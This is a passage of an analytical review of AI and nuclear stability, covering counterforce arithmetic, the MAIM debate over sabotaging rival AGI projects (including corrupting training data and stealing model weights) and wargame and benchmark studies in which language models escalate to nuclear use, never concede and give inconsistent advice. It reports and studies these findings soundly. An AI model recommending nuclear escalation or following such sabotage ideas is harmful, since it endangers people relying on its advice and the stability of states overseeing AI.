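A peacetime attack would also make this problem smaller, because most submarines would be in port and only a few at sea. If three were at sea and the attacker had a 90 per cent chance of sinking each, it would sink all three about 73 per cent of the time. It would also have to destroy all the victim's nuclear forces on land before the victim's leaders could respond, which Pimpale thinks would take at least 15 minutes.

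### Silos

Silo locations are known, so a silo's survival depends on whether a warhead can land close enough to destroy it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, says in its *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) that American silos can survive anything except multiple strikes by high-yield warheads. It argues that an enemy would have to attack on a huge scale to disarm the United States. CSIS is more worried about China, which is building many silos and so has a nuclear force that is more vulnerable than its size suggests. Both could be right, since attacks on American and Chinese silos would involve different weapons and different numbers of targets.

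A standard formula shows why better accuracy has made silos less safe. Engineers measure accuracy by C, the radius within which half the warheads land. If R is the distance at which an explosion destroys the silo, the chance that one warhead destroys it is 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²). When R and C are both 200 metres, the chance is 50 per cent. Reducing C to 100 metres raises it to about 94 per cent. To get the same improvement without better accuracy, the attacker would need a warhead eight times as powerful.

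If an attacker aimed two such warheads at each of 100 silos and none malfunctioned, it would have about a 68 per cent chance of destroying every silo. Pimpale cites a secret 1983 American study that found the new MX missile might, under generous assumptions, destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. At two warheads per silo, that would have taken nearly 2,800 warheads.

Geist and Lohn thought AI might also help conventional weapons destroy silos. They considered this especially destabilising because a leader could threaten a conventional attack much more believably than a nuclear one. Russia has planned an active defence called Mozyr for its new Sarmat missiles. It would try to make incoming warheads explode slightly too far from the silo to destroy it.

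### Missile defence

The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of success, according to Pimpale. If the shots are independent, firing four at one missile gives about a 96 per cent chance of stopping it.

On paper, missile defence looks surprisingly effective. Suppose an attacker has a 97 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and each surviving launcher fires one missile with one warhead. Four interceptors for each missile would raise the attacker's chance of escaping unharmed from 5 per cent to about 88 per cent.

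Small changes to the assumptions would undermine this result. If each missile carried four warheads, the three surviving missiles would carry twelve, and the defender would need 48 interceptors to fire four at each warhead. Decoys would use up more interceptors. The shots are also unlikely to be independent, because a warhead that evades one interceptor will probably evade the next. Pimpale himself calls present defences grossly inadequate.

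He proposes adding about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. He needs this many because satellites in low orbit circle the Earth, and only a small fraction are near any launch site at a given moment. Submarines add to the problem because a submarine fires all its missiles from one place, where only the interceptors overhead can reach them.

The cost of launching the interceptors has fallen sharply. If each weighed a tonne, launching them all would have cost about $6.5 trillion at the Space Shuttle's price of $65,000 a kilogram, and would cost $150 billion at the Falcon Heavy's price. Fetter and Sankaran think SpaceX's reusable Starship might bring the price down to $500 a kilogram, which would cut the total to $50 billion, spread over about 1,000 flights. This part of the saving comes from reusable rockets rather than AI. The interceptors themselves would be a separate expense, and Pimpale expects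 AI to make them cheap.

### Attacks on the command network

*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes how hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones could leave a state too little time to respond before an attack crippled its command system. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that autonomous weapons might disable command centres especially quickly. The loss of command is the common cause that helped the attacker so much in the launcher example, and bringing it about may take less effort than hunting launchers one at a time.

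States know this and have spent decades making sure that no single failure cuts off all their forces from orders. In 1968 the United States introduced an automated system for sending orders to its nuclear forces. A person had to start it, but it could then finish transmitting a message even if the command centres were destroyed. The satellite constellations that Fetter and Sankaran describe would add many more routes for messages. *Out of the Loop Again* also discusses a more drastic remedy, automated retaliation.

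None of these works estimates the probability that such an attack would succeed. If the attacker missed a single backup link, every launcher might still receive its orders.

### What nobody has recalculated

No study since 2023 appears to have rerun RAND's launcher model, or built an equivalent for submarines, with general AI on one or both sides. Fetter and Sankaran give new figures for satellites and rockets, but they treat machine learning as one technology among five. *Against racing to AGI* says AI could make missiles and submarines much easier to find, and it cites 2019 work by Horowitz on the danger to command systems. ChinaTalk likewise listed making the oceans transparent among AI's possible future capabilities.

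Pimpale comes closest to a new calculation, but he calls his analysis qualitative because much of the necessary information is secret or hard to compute independently. The opposing case is no more exact. Winter-Levy and Lalwani presented it to 80,000 Hours mostly through argument and example, and Geist's 2025 framework for RAND addresses the limits of computation rather than the odds of a successful strike.

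Conclusion 2 still holds for launchers on patrol, though for narrower reasons than in 2018. Sensors are much less of an obstacle now that satellites are so cheap. Flight time is still an obstacle unless the attacker can correct its weapons' course in flight or base them nearby. The conclusion never covered launchers in their garrisons, so it has little bearing on a surprise attack.

General AI may change the numbers most through its effect on decoys. If each of 100 launchers had nine convincing dummies, an attacker who needed three W88 warheads per target would need 3,000 warheads instead of 300. A program that could reliably tell the launchers from the dummies would bring the number back down to 300, but one that helped the defender build better dummies would cancel that reduction.

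## The race to AGI as a cause of war

Turning a lead in AI into a weapon that could disarm a rival would take years, if it is possible at all. A rival that expects this to happen could attack first, striking the data centres where the leading state trains its AI. The two governments might then escalate towards nuclear war even though neither had put any AI into its nuclear forces. This route to a nuclear crisis is the newer literature's main addition to the subject.

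The 2018–2021 studies came close to the idea that a race to AGI could cause war. Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a rival's investment in AI could cause insecurity before the technology was ready. But the early studies emphasised how a state might react by changing its own forces, such as by adopting a riskier launch posture, building more weapons or fielding software hastily. When participants in RAND's Arlington workshop talked about attacking an AI, they meant attacking the sensors and communications links of a system already hunting for launchers. None of the eight earlier conclusions concerns an attack on AI research.

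A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from gaining a feared future advantage. Governments considered such attacks early in the nuclear age. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They think leaders who feared a rival's superintelligence might reason the same way.

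### Why a rival might not wait

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival could control it. The rival might gain a strategic monopoly if it kept control, and the superintelligence might kill everyone if it didn't. A government therefore has a reason to intervene before it knows which outcome is more likely.

They also expect the decisive advance to come quickly, through an "intelligence recursion" in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. They imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. At that rate, the seven-month lead over China that Pimpale credits to the United States would equal nearly six years of research at the old pace.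 Factories and sea trials would not speed up as much, so the lead in weapons would grow more slowly.

Competition could also make governments reckless. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials in an AI race would accept a 10 per cent or greater risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

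Their last premise is that sabotage is easy and protection is hard. No defence can currently stop hypersonic missiles from hitting a data centre above ground. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars, though they cite no source for these estimates. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction.

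"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that any state bidding for AI dominance should expect a rival to disable its project. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and says the leading AI powers are already in it. It argues that the standoff needs no treaty, only a shared understanding of the danger.

### The ladder of sabotage

A state could interfere with a rival's project in many ways, which Hendrycks and colleagues arrange as an escalation ladder.

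| Step | Examples | Would the target notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Read developers' workplace messages, break into their phones | Perhaps not |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupt training data, make chips fail more often, steal the model's parameters | It might suspect an ordinary fault |
| Overt cyberattack | Disable cooling or power, delete code | Yes, though perhaps not who did it |
| Physical attack | Strike data centres or the power plants that supply them | Yes |
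| Broader hostilities | Attack many data centres, threaten targets unrelated to AI | Yes |

They would rather states stayed on the lower steps, and they think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. Their precedent is Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. Covert sabotage may work especially well against AI projects because training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes. If a sabotaged model turned out worse than expected, its developers might blame their own methods.

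Several of their proposals aim to stop sabotage from turning into war. Governments would explain the ladder of escalation to one another in advance, so that nobody mistook a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a general attack. They would build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Keeping AI chips away from extremists and reckless governments would leave the decisions to states that can be deterred.

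Inspections would help governments tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs consumer services. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could inspect the code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was building a forbidden model, whereas a human inspector might leave with trade secrets. They admit that this is speculative, and each side would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the inspector. Eventually, states might install joint off-switches. The standoff is supposed to last only until states have better ways to verify what others are doing.

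### Pre-emption in place of retaliation

The name MAIM invites a comparison with mutual assured destruction (MAD), but the two threats work differently.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat should prevent | A nuclear attack | A bid for AI dominance |
| What the other side would do | Retaliate with nuclear weapons | Sabotage the project |
| When it would act | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
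| What it has to know | That an attack has happened, and who made it | How close the project is to success |
| What it risks by waiting | Little, if its forces can survive | Possibly its last chance to act |

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept that MAIM rests on pre-emption and compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They think critics are wrong to judge it as a form of retaliation. The saboteur does not need to prove who attacked whom, for example, because it acts on what the rival is building. The risk of sabotage can also discourage a project even if nobody could trace the saboteur.

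Michael Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, thinks the difference is more serious. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that MAIM inverts the logic of nuclear peace, which depended on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike. A government whose submarines can survive an attack has time to check a doubtful warning, but under MAIM, the rival's AI may become able to protect itself while a government waits for better information.

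MAIM does have one advantage over MAD in that its threat is easier to believe, at least on the lower steps of the ladder. Retaliation cannot save a country that a nuclear attack has already destroyed, so an attacker may doubt that the threat is sincere. Sabotaging a dangerous project, however, would directly benefit the saboteur.

### The critics and the reply

Mazarr, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, all of RAND, criticised MAIM in a 2025 essay. They doubted that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Even a low error rate would matter if governments watched each other constantly. In an invented example, two governments each check the other's programme once a month, and each check has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly finding that a recursion has begun. Over two years, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 62 per cent if the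 errors were independent. A real monitoring system would have no past recursions from which to estimate its error rate.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence about rivals would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They may be right that the fear would exist anyway, but their case then depends on MAIM making that fear less dangerous by giving governments a reason to accept inspections and to explain what they would not tolerate. The critics instead expect each side to study the other with near-paranoid intensity, in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a phrase Mazarr quotes from the essay. No country has tried the policy, so neither prediction has been tested.

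The RAND critics also saw no obvious threshold at which to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is such a threshold, and that a red line can work without being exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and rivals still seem unwilling to test the limit. But everyone would notice if an attack shut down the power grid, whereas a recursion would take place inside a developer's computers. A company could also keep a few people in the process to approve the machines' decisions, and governments might then disagree about whether the research was still fully autonomous.

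David Abecassis, another critic, argued that a recursion might produce superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months or years. If Abecassis is right, states would need an earlier red line, which would be further from the danger and harder to justify. Hendrycks and Khoja think transparency could make earlier lines possible.

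Rehman and colleagues also questioned whether the threat would deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that rivals could direct their threats at the riskiest methods, leaving a state free to develop AI more slowly. The state would then have something to lose by racing. They add that protecting a project against sabotage would take money and effort away from research. Their reply answers the objection fairly well if the slower method is attractive enough, but a leader who expects a recursion to bring victory may still gamble on it.

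Mazarr disagrees with Hendrycks and Khoja about escalation partly because they assume different numbers of targets. According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the narrower task of disabling the few enormous facilities that a leading project needs, or blocking its supply of chips. Sabotage will be easier if developers keep training their best models in a few places, but Mazarr expects computing to become more spread out.

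MAIM also relies on sabotage both to warn a rival and to avoid escalation, and these aims conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja write that an early act of sabotage can itself signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. But the attacks least likely to cause escalation are the ones a victim might mistake for bad luck, and a government that does not know it was attacked cannot learn from the attack. A clear warning requires a more visible attack, which is also more likely to provoke retaliation.

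Hendrycks and Khoja consider escalation unavoidable if states do nothing. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing its rivals' best models or disrupting their work. Russia also has a very large nuclear arsenal, so a stable arrangement between Washington and Beijing might leave out the most frightened nuclear power.

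### How much a state would really lose

The case for attacking an AI project is strongest if losing the race would leave a state defenceless. RAND and Perry World House asked six specialists about the dangers of the race and published their papers together as *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The specialists disagree about how large the danger is and when it would be greatest.

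James Fearon, a political scientist, thinks a state with nuclear weapons could tolerate losing the race to AGI. Like Winter-Levy, he cites North Korea and expects the outcome of a nuclear crisis to depend on which side will accept more risk. He compares such a crisis to an auction, and a conventional war to a wrestling match decided by size and strength. AGI might make a country much richer and better armed, but a nuclear-armed opponent could still compete by accepting risk.

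Fearon's arguments against a disarming strike resemble those of Winter-Levy and Lalwani, but he adds some unusual ways for a threatened state to preserve its ability to retaliate. It could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, Russia could keep missile submarines in Lake Baikal and the United States could keep them in Lake Superior. Hidden bombs would be extremely provocative if discovered, so smuggling them might preserve deterrence while making a crisis more likely.

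He therefore sees little reason for panic or preventive attack, and worries more that AGI will help small groups make biological weapons or spread distrust. But he admits that AGI could weaken a state's retaliatory forces until the state changed how it deployed them. Leaders might attack during that interval even if he is right about the long run.

Mueller takes up this problem in his own paper for the collection. He argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI more than on what it can do. For a preventive attack to happen, leaders must want to stop the rival and must also decide that attacking is a good idea. Mueller concentrates on the second condition and describes three ways to influence that decision:

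- A state can protect its AI projects by defending, hiding or duplicating them, so that an attack looks unlikely to succeed.
- It can threaten to retaliate.
- It can reassure its rivals, for example by sharing information or technology.

Cheap, secret sabotage weakens two of these. Protection deters an attacker only if trying is expensive, because a state loses little by attempting a cheap attack that will probably fail. A threat to retaliate means little if nobody can establish who was responsible. A missile strike would be easier to deter because it is expensive and obvious. This partly supports Hendrycks and colleagues, because the lower steps of their escalation ladder would be hard to prevent.

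Mueller also points out that China might not want to attack. It could let American companies make the expensive discoveries, steal or copy the results, and aim to put them to better use. In that case, an attack would damage something China hoped to exploit.

### A model in which catastrophe does not deter

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that competitors do not become more careful as the potential damage from a mistake grows if that damage would hurt them all equally. Tan, who works on finance, uses a mathematical model of two states racing to deploy AGI. In the model's "suicide region", each state rushes to deploy although it expects to lose by doing so.

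The state that deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. The model has five quantities:

- **V** is the value of AGI that works as intended.
- **S** is the share of that value that goes to the follower.
- **π** is the probability that the AGI works as intended.
- **D** is the cost to each state if it does not, and causes a global catastrophe.
- **I** is the leader's investment, which it cannot recover.

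The expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state prefers to lead when the leader's payoff is higher. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both payoffs and cancels out, so a state will deploy once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

Suppose I = 1, D = 100 and π = 0.9, and the winner takes everything, so S = 0. Each state will deploy once AGI is worth about 1.1, although the leader would break even only at about 12. The suicide region lies between those two values. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the break-even value would rise to about 112, but the states would still deploy at about 1.1.

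A state that believes it is safer than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it puts its own chance of success at 90 per cent and its rival's at 80 per cent, deploying first appears to avoid an expected loss of 10. That is more than the investment of 1, so the state would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it. Tan calls this the saviour premium.

Tan contrasts the race with a nuclear standoff. There, a state will strike first only if the value of winning exceeds

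V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

In this formula, π is now the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, and D is now the damage from nuclear war. I is still the cost of acting, and V* is the value above which the attack is worthwhile. With I = 1 and D = 100, V* is about 12 when π is 0.9 and 910 when π is 0.1. An attack is therefore far less attractive when the rival can probably retaliate or when war would be more destructive.

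This is also the formula for the AGI leader's break-even value when S = 0. The two cases differ only in the payoff to the state that waits. Tan sets this payoff at zero in the nuclear case, because the state survives and nothing changes. In the AGI race, the waiting state shares in any catastrophe and gets nothing if its rival succeeds.

Tan justifies this by assuming that the winner will dominate the loser completely, leaving it no credible second strike. Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani dispute that assumption. If the loser kept a working nuclear arsenal, it could probably keep its territory and some of its influence, and S would be above zero. At S = 0.4, the deployment threshold in the example rises from 1.1 to about 5.6. At S = 0.5, a state gains nothing by leading and never deploys just to be first. The example shows that the result depends heavily on Tan's assumption, although an arsenal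 cannot be converted precisely into a share of the prize.

The threat of retaliation could also make the harm from a disaster count in the decision again. Tan shows that a penalty that falls only on the leader does not cancel out, and therefore argues that developers should have to deposit money, which they would forfeit if they deployed without a safety certificate. Nuclear retaliation against a state that tried to use AGI to dominate others might have a similar effect, unless the resulting war damaged both sides equally.

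Tan also limits each state to deploying or waiting, and assumes that if it waits, its rival will deploy. The model leaves out sabotage, which is the basis of MAIM. In a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, states can choose whether to race, and mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from unsafe AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan's result is best read as a warning about a race already under way between states that cannot stop each other.

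### Whether the danger peaks before or after AGI arrives

The early studies concluded that risk peaks just after a capability arrives (conclusion 5). However, a state that wants to stop a rival from building superintelligence has to act before the rival succeeds, so MAIM's proponents and critics both think the temptation to attack is greatest before AGI exists.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, also considers the period before AGI the most dangerous. She argues that uncertainty causes more miscalculation than capability does, and that a long approach to AGI would leave governments guessing about each other for years. She would prefer a faster race in which governments could roughly estimate their rivals' progress from published test results and the computing power used. Once AGI arrived, it could help leaders predict how an opponent would interpret a blockade or new sanctions.

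Miles Brundage, who studies AI policy, sees speed as the danger. He writes that companies already shorten their safety tests to keep up with competitors, and that governments would do the same. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to one another faster than people can intervene. The Cold War became somewhat stable only after years of diplomacy and strategic thought, while AI could change the balance in weeks or months.

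Their forecasts explain part of the disagreement. Kreps assumed in 2025 that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Moving faster might usefully shorten decades of uncertainty, but if Brundage is right, that period will be short anyway and haste will mainly mean less testing.

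Kreps's historical example fits conclusion 5 at least as well as it fits her own argument. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. These crises all came after the atomic bomb had arrived, which suggests that a new weapon can remain dangerous for more than a decade while states work out what it means.

Greater transparency prevents false alarms early in a race but could set off a crisis near the end. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race while both states are far from AGI, since each can see that it has time for safety research. But when monitoring shows that one state is close to AGI, the other may rush out an unsafe system of its own or, under MAIM, might choose sabotage.

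Conclusion 5 is therefore too broad. It still makes sense for accidents and misplaced trust, which require someone to be using the system. But the risk of preventive attacks probably rises as AGI approaches. It might not fall immediately afterwards, because a state that reached AGI first could attack others to preserve its lead, as Mueller notes. All of this is reasoning from incentives, with no more data to support it than there was in 2018.

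Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. There would then be no single moment when one country gained complete dominance or its rivals knew they had to attack. He adds that American and Chinese leaders do not seem to expect such a moment, although this could change.

### Surviving the transition

Mazarr would replace MAIM with a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, avoid falling far behind, and prepare society for AI-assisted attacks and accidents. It would hide, disperse and defend its AI facilities so that nobody could expect to destroy them in one strike.

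In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (RAND, April 2026), Frelinger and Mueller propose something similar. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as they appeared, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. The strategy draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and is meant to help the United States avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes.

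Both proposals recommend the kind of protection that Hendrycks and colleagues want states to give up. Each side can find support in the Cold War. Protecting missiles so that they could survive an attack made deterrence more stable, while trying to protect cities threatened to undermine it. An AI project has something in common with both, since it is a valuable target that could also produce the weapons to disarm an enemy. If superintelligence cannot defeat a nuclear arsenal, protecting data centres removes a temptation to attack. If it can, a rival may see the protection as preparation for conquest and attack before the data centres are secure.

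Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that traditional arms control can help, because military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart. They suggest a cartel of leading states and companies that would enforce common standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, to make military systems recognisable. These standards would help with the inspections that MAIM needs, but a project to build superintelligence might look civilian until very late.

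The United States and China have at least begun to talk. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced an AI-incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September 2026, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The two governments are due to hold their next exchange by November.

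## AI advice, decision speed and human control in a nuclear crisis

If a race to AGI or another dispute brings two nuclear states close to war, their leaders may ask an AI what to do. According to Conclusion 3, AI will advise leaders rather than launch nuclear weapons, and the danger is that they will trust its advice too much. When participants in RAND's workshops discussed this in 2017, no program could talk through a crisis in ordinary language. Language models now can, and researchers have begun to test what they recommend.

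### The forecast about trust

Geist and Lohn expected commanders to trust an AI adviser once it had outplayed people in parts of a military wargame, perhaps by 2040. They worried that everyday use would encourage this trust, because people would gain confidence in a program that planned routes and answered simple e-mails well, even though those tasks have little to do with nuclear war. Unlike a system for tracking missile launchers, which does harm when the enemy overrates it, an adviser does more harm when its owner trusts it too much.

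Officials may come to trust AI advice without first seeing AI win wargames. They can already put questions about a crisis to the same kind of model that drafts their letters. In *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, Jacobs quotes Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy specialist, who says that major powers already use AI in wargames. Zhao is unsure how far they use it in real military decisions.

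In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues added evidence of automation bias from flight simulators and air-defence crews. They also feared that wars fought at machine speed would leave leaders too little time to think. Experiments have since shifted from testing people who receive a machine's advice to mostly testing the machine itself.

### Models as national leaders

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five language models run invented countries. All five escalated in some form, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. That year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated US-China crisis with no nuclear options. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and reacted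 strongly to how the scenario was framed.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London then tested newer models in a simulated nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two imaginary powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had better technology and 1,944 warheads, while the other had a larger army and 347 warheads. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announced intention, and both sides moved at the same time.

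The models played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played 12 games against the other models and one against itself, so it led a country 14 times. The table shows Payne's percentages as counts.

| Highest level reached, out of 14 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Strategic nuclear threat or higher | 9 | 4 | 5 |
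| Strategic nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2 |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). No model used any of the eight actions that involved conceding something, even when it was losing. Threats seldom worked, and the opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions.

The share of games in which a side fired a nuclear weapon may be lower than 95 per cent, because that figure counts every action at or above the tactical threshold on Payne's ladder. The ladder ranks a threat of strategic attack above tactical use, so a side that only made such a threat counts as having crossed the threshold. Claude described one of these threats as "staying below actual nuclear use".

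Accidents also raised some of the totals. The simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more violent one, to represent technical failures and unauthorised acts. Both of GPT-5.2's strategic wars began this way, after it had chosen a less extreme action. Only Gemini started one deliberately. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of games. Jacobs wrongly reported these accidents as the models going further than their own reasoning supported.

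### What made them escalate

GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in all eight games whose scenario set a deadline, but in only one of the six without a deadline. Against other models, it lost every game without a deadline and won three-quarters of those with one. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained under one set of conditions may be dangerous under another. He acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story, because each deadline belonged to a particular scenario.

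The game's rules may also explain GPT-5.2's late nuclear attacks. Both sides moved at the same time, so a country could respond to an attack only on the next turn and couldn't respond at all to one on the final turn. A model facing certain defeat on that turn could use nuclear weapons without facing retaliation in the game. Real leaders would face the consequences of such an attack, and second-strike capability exists to make those consequences unbearable. The late attacks may therefore be better evidence about games with a known end date than about nuclear deterrence.

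The scoring also favoured escalation. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory, which represented strategic advantage in general, and a large enough gain won the game. Every game had a winner, including those that reached strategic nuclear war. Some instructions also encouraged escalation. One country had the role of aggressor, and Claude justified a nuclear threat by citing its scenario's statement that the opportunity might not come again.

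Payne replies that each of the three models played both countries, and that they behaved very differently when given the same profiles. This shows that the instructions did not fully determine the models' behavior, but not how much the models would have escalated without those instructions.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), AI players led Red and Blue, two nuclear states with an old border dispute, and could write their own moves instead of choosing from a list. In the first version, neither side had a set objective, and the players avoided war despite some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, Red had to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

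League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives cause the escalation, rather than any disposition in the model. They are responding to Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame training data that contains much more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about de-escalation. Both could be right, since an objective might lead a model to draw on the most aggressive material it has learned. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell the explanations apart. They also do not know whether their first two games were calmer than Payne's because they lacked objectives or because the models were free to write their own moves. Running many games with each feature alone, with both and with neither would help to answer that.

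A government that used an AI adviser would almost certainly give it objectives. If League and Dawson are right, the official who writes the instructions may influence the advice more than the company that trained the model.

### The same question, five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is less realistic than a game but collects many more answers. Researchers from CSIS and Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, wrote 151 scenarios and varied which real country was making the decision. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

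In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, use of conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of these were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

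Both experiments included GPT-5.2, so differences between models alone cannot explain the gap between under 2 per cent and 95 per cent. Part of the gap arises because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 31 choices each. If every choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it. With a 9 per cent chance, about 95 per cent would. This is only a rough guide, because choices in a real game depend on one another, but it shows how a model that rarely recommends nuclear use can still produce it often in a long crisis.

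The models' inconsistency matters more for an adviser, because an official who asked once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. A model gave the same answer in all five runs of an escalation question only 43 per cent of the time, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

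A computer can rerun a question quickly, so an adviser could run it many times and show the range of answers. That would expose an unstable recommendation, but consistent advice can still be bad. Gemini, the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, also chose nuclear use most often.

The models' advice varied greatly with the country receiving it. Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up about 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. This difference may be sensible, because some states rely on early nuclear threats. The answers also appeared to reflect some knowledge of national policy, since a quarter of those for China in a small sample mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences that described the country's survival as at stake and raised the option of a nuclear strike had a smaller effect. It significantly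 increased nuclear answers for three models, by at most about 8 percentage points.

Language may matter too. All the questions were in English, and Jensen and colleagues cite an experiment in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when reasoning in Japanese.

### From player to adviser

Even with an imaginary crisis, these experiments can reveal real faults that would disqualify an adviser, such as a model changing its recommendation when somebody merely asks again. But they cannot show that a model is fit for the job. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns against reading the results as a ranking of models for nuclear decision support, and adds that careful testing would not by itself show that a model was ready.

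One reason is that a government would add secret documents, standing instructions and perhaps other software to the model that researchers tested, and any of these could change the answers. Its staff would also ask follow-up questions. Jensen and colleagues allowed one answer from a fixed list, which left out private messages to the enemy, consultation with allies and requests for more information. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers, often to combine several options or attach conditions to one. In Payne's simulation the models played leaders who had to act, and a model asked to describe the risks of three plans as an adviser might behave differently.

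A larger gap is that neither Payne's games nor the CSIS benchmark tested whether people would believe bad advice from an AI, which is the danger in conclusion 3. Jensen and colleagues leave the effect on human decisions to future research. A direct test would put officials or officers through the same crisis with and without an AI adviser, make some of the advice deliberately wrong, and record how often they followed it. Varying the time allowed would show whether time pressure made them trust the adviser more.

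There is also little evidence of human behaviour to compare the models with. Payne's study and the benchmark had no human players. Lamparth and colleagues did use experts, but experts in a wargame know that nobody will die. League and Dawson note that games bias human players towards action too. Payne points out that the historical record is also short. No great-power crisis in about 80 years has led to nuclear use, which may be due to a strong taboo or to luck.

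### How much time there is to decide

During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's committee of advisers met for 43 recorded hours. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, estimates that a president might have five minutes to respond to a missile warning. AI could ease or worsen this time pressure.

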